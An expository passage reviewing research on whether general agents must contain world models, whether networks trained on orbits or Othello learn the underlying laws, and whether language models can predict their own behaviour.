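Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents, because any sufficiently general agent has a world model whether or not its designers gave it one. They state that they proved only that the agent's policy contains the information in a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. The theorem would also apply to a huge table that listed the right action for every goal and history. An experimenter could recover the transition probabilities from this table, even though the table would not make predictions.

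The theorem also requires the agent to have less knowledge than the earlier one does. When two quantities can change in the same step, an agent can plan perfectly if it knows how likely each combination is, even if it doesn't know which causes the other. It needs to know the causal direction only if someone intervenes on one of them. Coping with new environments therefore takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

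#### Agents that randomize or cannot see

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes some of the assumptions. The result still holds for agents that choose at random, provided their failure rate is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that tossed a coin to choose between the red and blue buttons would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, yet its choices would reveal nothing about the door.

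He also shows that simpler goals are enough. An experimenter can ask the agent to choose between a run of successes and a run of failures. Suppose the agent would rather try for three failures in a row than one success, but would rather try for one success than four failures in a row. If p is the probability of success, then

$$(1-p)^4\;\le\;p\;\le\;(1-p)^3$$

so p is between about 0.28 and 0.32. For agents that don't randomize, the error from such questions shrinks in proportion to log n / n, which is faster than in the original theorem.

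His extension to agents that can't fully observe their environment holds even if every state looks the same. Oddly, then, an agent that can never tell where it is must still know the world's transition probabilities. Cifuentes explains that the goals used in the proof don't require the agent to find its way around. A blindfolded robot that moves at random will eventually push the door ten times, and the goal sets no time limit. The robot's only real decision is which button to press at the start, and to make it, the robot needs the door's probability and some arithmetic.

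This explanation weakens the original theorem as an answer to Brooks. The goals in the proof are close to direct questions about probabilities, so an agent that does well on them unsurprisingly knows the answers. A robot could be excellent at cleaning, cooking and repairs and still do badly when asked to open a door at most seven times in ten. Richens and colleagues expect that many other sets of goals would also be sufficient, but leave identifying them to later work. If people find such a set among the tasks they want agents to do, the theorem will be much stronger evidence against model-free shortcuts.

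Cifuentes identifies two changes that could make the theorem false. If an agent were penalized for taking too long, moving at random would no longer be optimal, and the theorem might not hold. If goals refer to what the agent observes instead of the true state, a competent agent need not know the transition probabilities. For example, in a world where every state looks the same, those probabilities don't affect what it should do. AIXI's goal also refers only to what it observes.

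Stating goals in terms of true states also limits how much the method can help people read an unfamiliar world model. Richens and colleagues suggest that people could extract a model from a capable agent and use it to check whether the agent's plans are safe. But the experimenter has to name the states in her questions. She can learn how often the door opens only because she and the robot already agree on what a door is, and ontology identification has to supply that agreement.

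#### Why nothing follows about a model of the self

The agents in these theorems are dualistic, so the states of the environment don't include the agent's memory or processor. An agent could know every transition probability exactly and still have no model of itself. In the Heating Up game, two agents that take the same action can get different rewards, depending on how hot they get. No single transition probability describes that action unless the state includes the agent's workings.

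Two of the other assumptions also conflict with the agent being part of the world. Meulemans and colleagues, in their criticism of standard reinforcement learning, stress that transition probabilities don't stay fixed when the environment contains other agents that are learning. Lewandowski and colleagues observe that an environment that runs an agent always has more capacity than the agent. No agent can therefore store accurate probabilities for every state of its actual world, and at best the theorem applies to a simplified description with a manageable number of states. Richens and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion from the difficulty of learning, arguing that agents can be reliably general only in domains where learning an accurate model is feasible.

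### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions from the shapes of their orbits. Isaac Newton later explained those orbits with a force law that also applied to problems Kepler's ellipses did not cover. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a neural network trained to predict orbits also learns Newton's force law. Unlike the studies of converging concepts, which compare networks with one another, this test compares a network with a known law.

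They trained a transformer, the type of network used in most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. With 109 million parameters, it was small by current standards. Each system had a star and up to ten planets, and the network learned to predict the next position from the previous ones. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position, and it could generate long orbits accurately.

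Vafa and colleagues then trained the network further on a small amount of data about a related quantity, the force on a planet. This force depends in a simple way on the masses and the distance, so a network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should have needed only a few examples to learn it. After training on the forces at 1 per cent of the points in our solar system's orbits, the network predicted the forces at the remaining points poorly.

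In a larger test on 10,000 solar systems, they used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. Applied to the network's predicted forces, it found a different formula for each of five samples, and none was Newton's. Three of the five don't even include the distance r. The formula for the second sample, shown here beside Newton's, depends on only one of the masses:

$$\text{Newton: } F\propto\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}\qquad\qquad\text{network, second sample: } F\propto\cos\!\big(\cos(2.19\,m_1)\big)$$

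A comparison model that received the true masses, velocities and positions led to the correct law in all five samples.

The force depends on the planet's own mass, which its orbit reveals very little about, but the network did not have to infer that mass from the orbit alone. The further training included the true force at two points of every test orbit. Since the masses stay the same throughout an orbit, the network only had to work out how the force changes with distance. Vafa and colleagues also trained a new network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motions reveal more about both masses, but the formula was still wrong.

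#### Boards that differ but allow the same moves

Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in Othello, a game in which players place discs on a 64-square board. They trained five types of network on the moves of 20 million games, without showing the networks the board. The move a network rated most likely was legal about 90 per cent of the time. To test whether the networks relied on the board when learning something new, they gave every board position a random label, 0 or 1, and trained each network on 100 labelled examples. A network that relies on the board should give the same label to two games that lead to the same position.

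On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike, about the same as an untrained transformer. It scored 0.62 for telling different boards apart, while the untrained one scored 0.84, so training it to predict moves had made it more likely to confuse different positions.

The networks tended to confuse boards that allow the same next moves. When the researchers trained one network to draw the board, it often drew a wrong position that had exactly the right set of legal moves. It had kept the distinctions its original task required and lost some of the others. This makes sense for a small predictor with limited capacity, but a later goal may depend on the distinctions it lost.

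#### Evidence that networks do represent the world

Other experiments on Othello suggest that trained networks do represent the board. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues reported that they could read the state of the board from the internal activity of a network trained only on moves. Researchers also alter such a representation and check whether the network's moves change as if the board had changed. If they do, this is stronger evidence than being able to read the board state, because it shows that the network uses the representation to choose its moves.

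These results are compatible with those of Vafa and colleagues, because a network may use a representation of the board to predict moves but not rely on it when learning a new task from 100 examples. A failure on their test is ambiguous, since it could come from the brief further training or from what the network had learned before. Vafa and colleagues do provide some evidence that the test measures something useful. Networks that scored better on it also did better on new tasks that depended on the board, such as working out which player had more discs.

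For gravity, the best contrary case that Vafa and colleagues cite is a 2023 experiment by Lemos and colleagues, who recovered Newton's law of gravitation from a network trained on orbits. They had built Newton's laws of motion into the network's design, so it only had to find the force. Their success shows that orbits contain enough information to recover the law once the learner has the right framework, but not that a network would find that framework on its own.

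Whether the orbit network has a world model therefore depends on the standard. It predicts what happens next very accurately, which is roughly what Richens and colleagues mean by the term. But it lacks the knowledge needed to predict what would happen if a rocket engine started pushing one of the planets, and Richens and Everitt proved that coping with such changes requires a causal model. The network was also small and trained only on coordinates. A large language model has been trained on textbooks that state Newton's law, so its successes and failures in physics could have quite different causes.

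### Language models that predict themselves

Reflective oracles made it possible to define ideal agents that predict their own actions. Researchers can test trained systems for this ability directly. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked language models what they would do in hypothetical situations, then put them in those situations to check the answers. In a typical question, the model saw the beginning of a sentence and had to give the second character of the words it would have added, without writing out any reasoning.

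A model could do well on such questions just by knowing how language models usually behave. To rule this out, Binder and colleagues trained two models on the same examples of one model's behaviour, then tested both on new types of prompt. If the examples were the only source of information, that model should have predicted its own behaviour no better than the other model did.

| Model whose behaviour is the target | Accuracy when it predicts itself | Accuracy of the other model |
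|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model could, so the difference can't be due to one of them being more capable overall. More examples didn't help much, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35 per cent after 10,000 examples. A model's ability to predict itself did depend on training. Before it, GPT-4o predicted itself correctly only 32.6 per cent of the time, little better than always guessing the most common answer.

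In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without giving it any new examples of self-prediction. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 per cent. It was therefore doing more than repeating memorized information about its old behaviour.

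#### A possible mechanism and its limits

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. To predict the second character of its answer to a prompt, a model may begin to compute the answer as usual and then read off the character. A program that tries to predict itself by running itself starts an endless chain of copies. The model avoids this because it simulates its answer to the simpler prompt rather than to the question about itself.

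Self-simulation would also explain where the models failed. They did no better than simple guessing at predicting the length of a long response, the name of the main character in a story they would write, or whether their review of a film would be favourable. A language model runs a new round of computation for each piece of a long text, and it can't fit all those rounds into the single round it has for a prediction. Binder's group did not examine the models' internals, so self-simulation remains a hypothesis.

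On some questions the models showed no special access to themselves. Llama learned to predict with 74.5 per cent accuracy whether it would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?", but GPT-4o learned to predict this about Llama with 76.5 per cent accuracy. An outside observer could evidently learn as much from examples as Llama could.

These findings come from models released by 2024, which much more capable systems have since replaced. GPT-3.5, the weakest of the four models studied, had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points in predicting itself, compared with about 17 points for Llama. More capable models may therefore have better access to their own behaviour, but four models are too few to establish a trend. The failures on long responses may also not persist in the models of 2026.

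The successful predictions concerned only a model's immediate output, but an embedded agent also has to predict how its computation and actions will affect the world it runs in. When Binder and colleagues tested the trained models on a wider set of questions about themselves and their circumstances, the models improved only on a task that resembled the training. The models also did not become clearly better at coordinating with copies of themselves, although a model that can predict its own choice has most of what it needs to predict a copy's.
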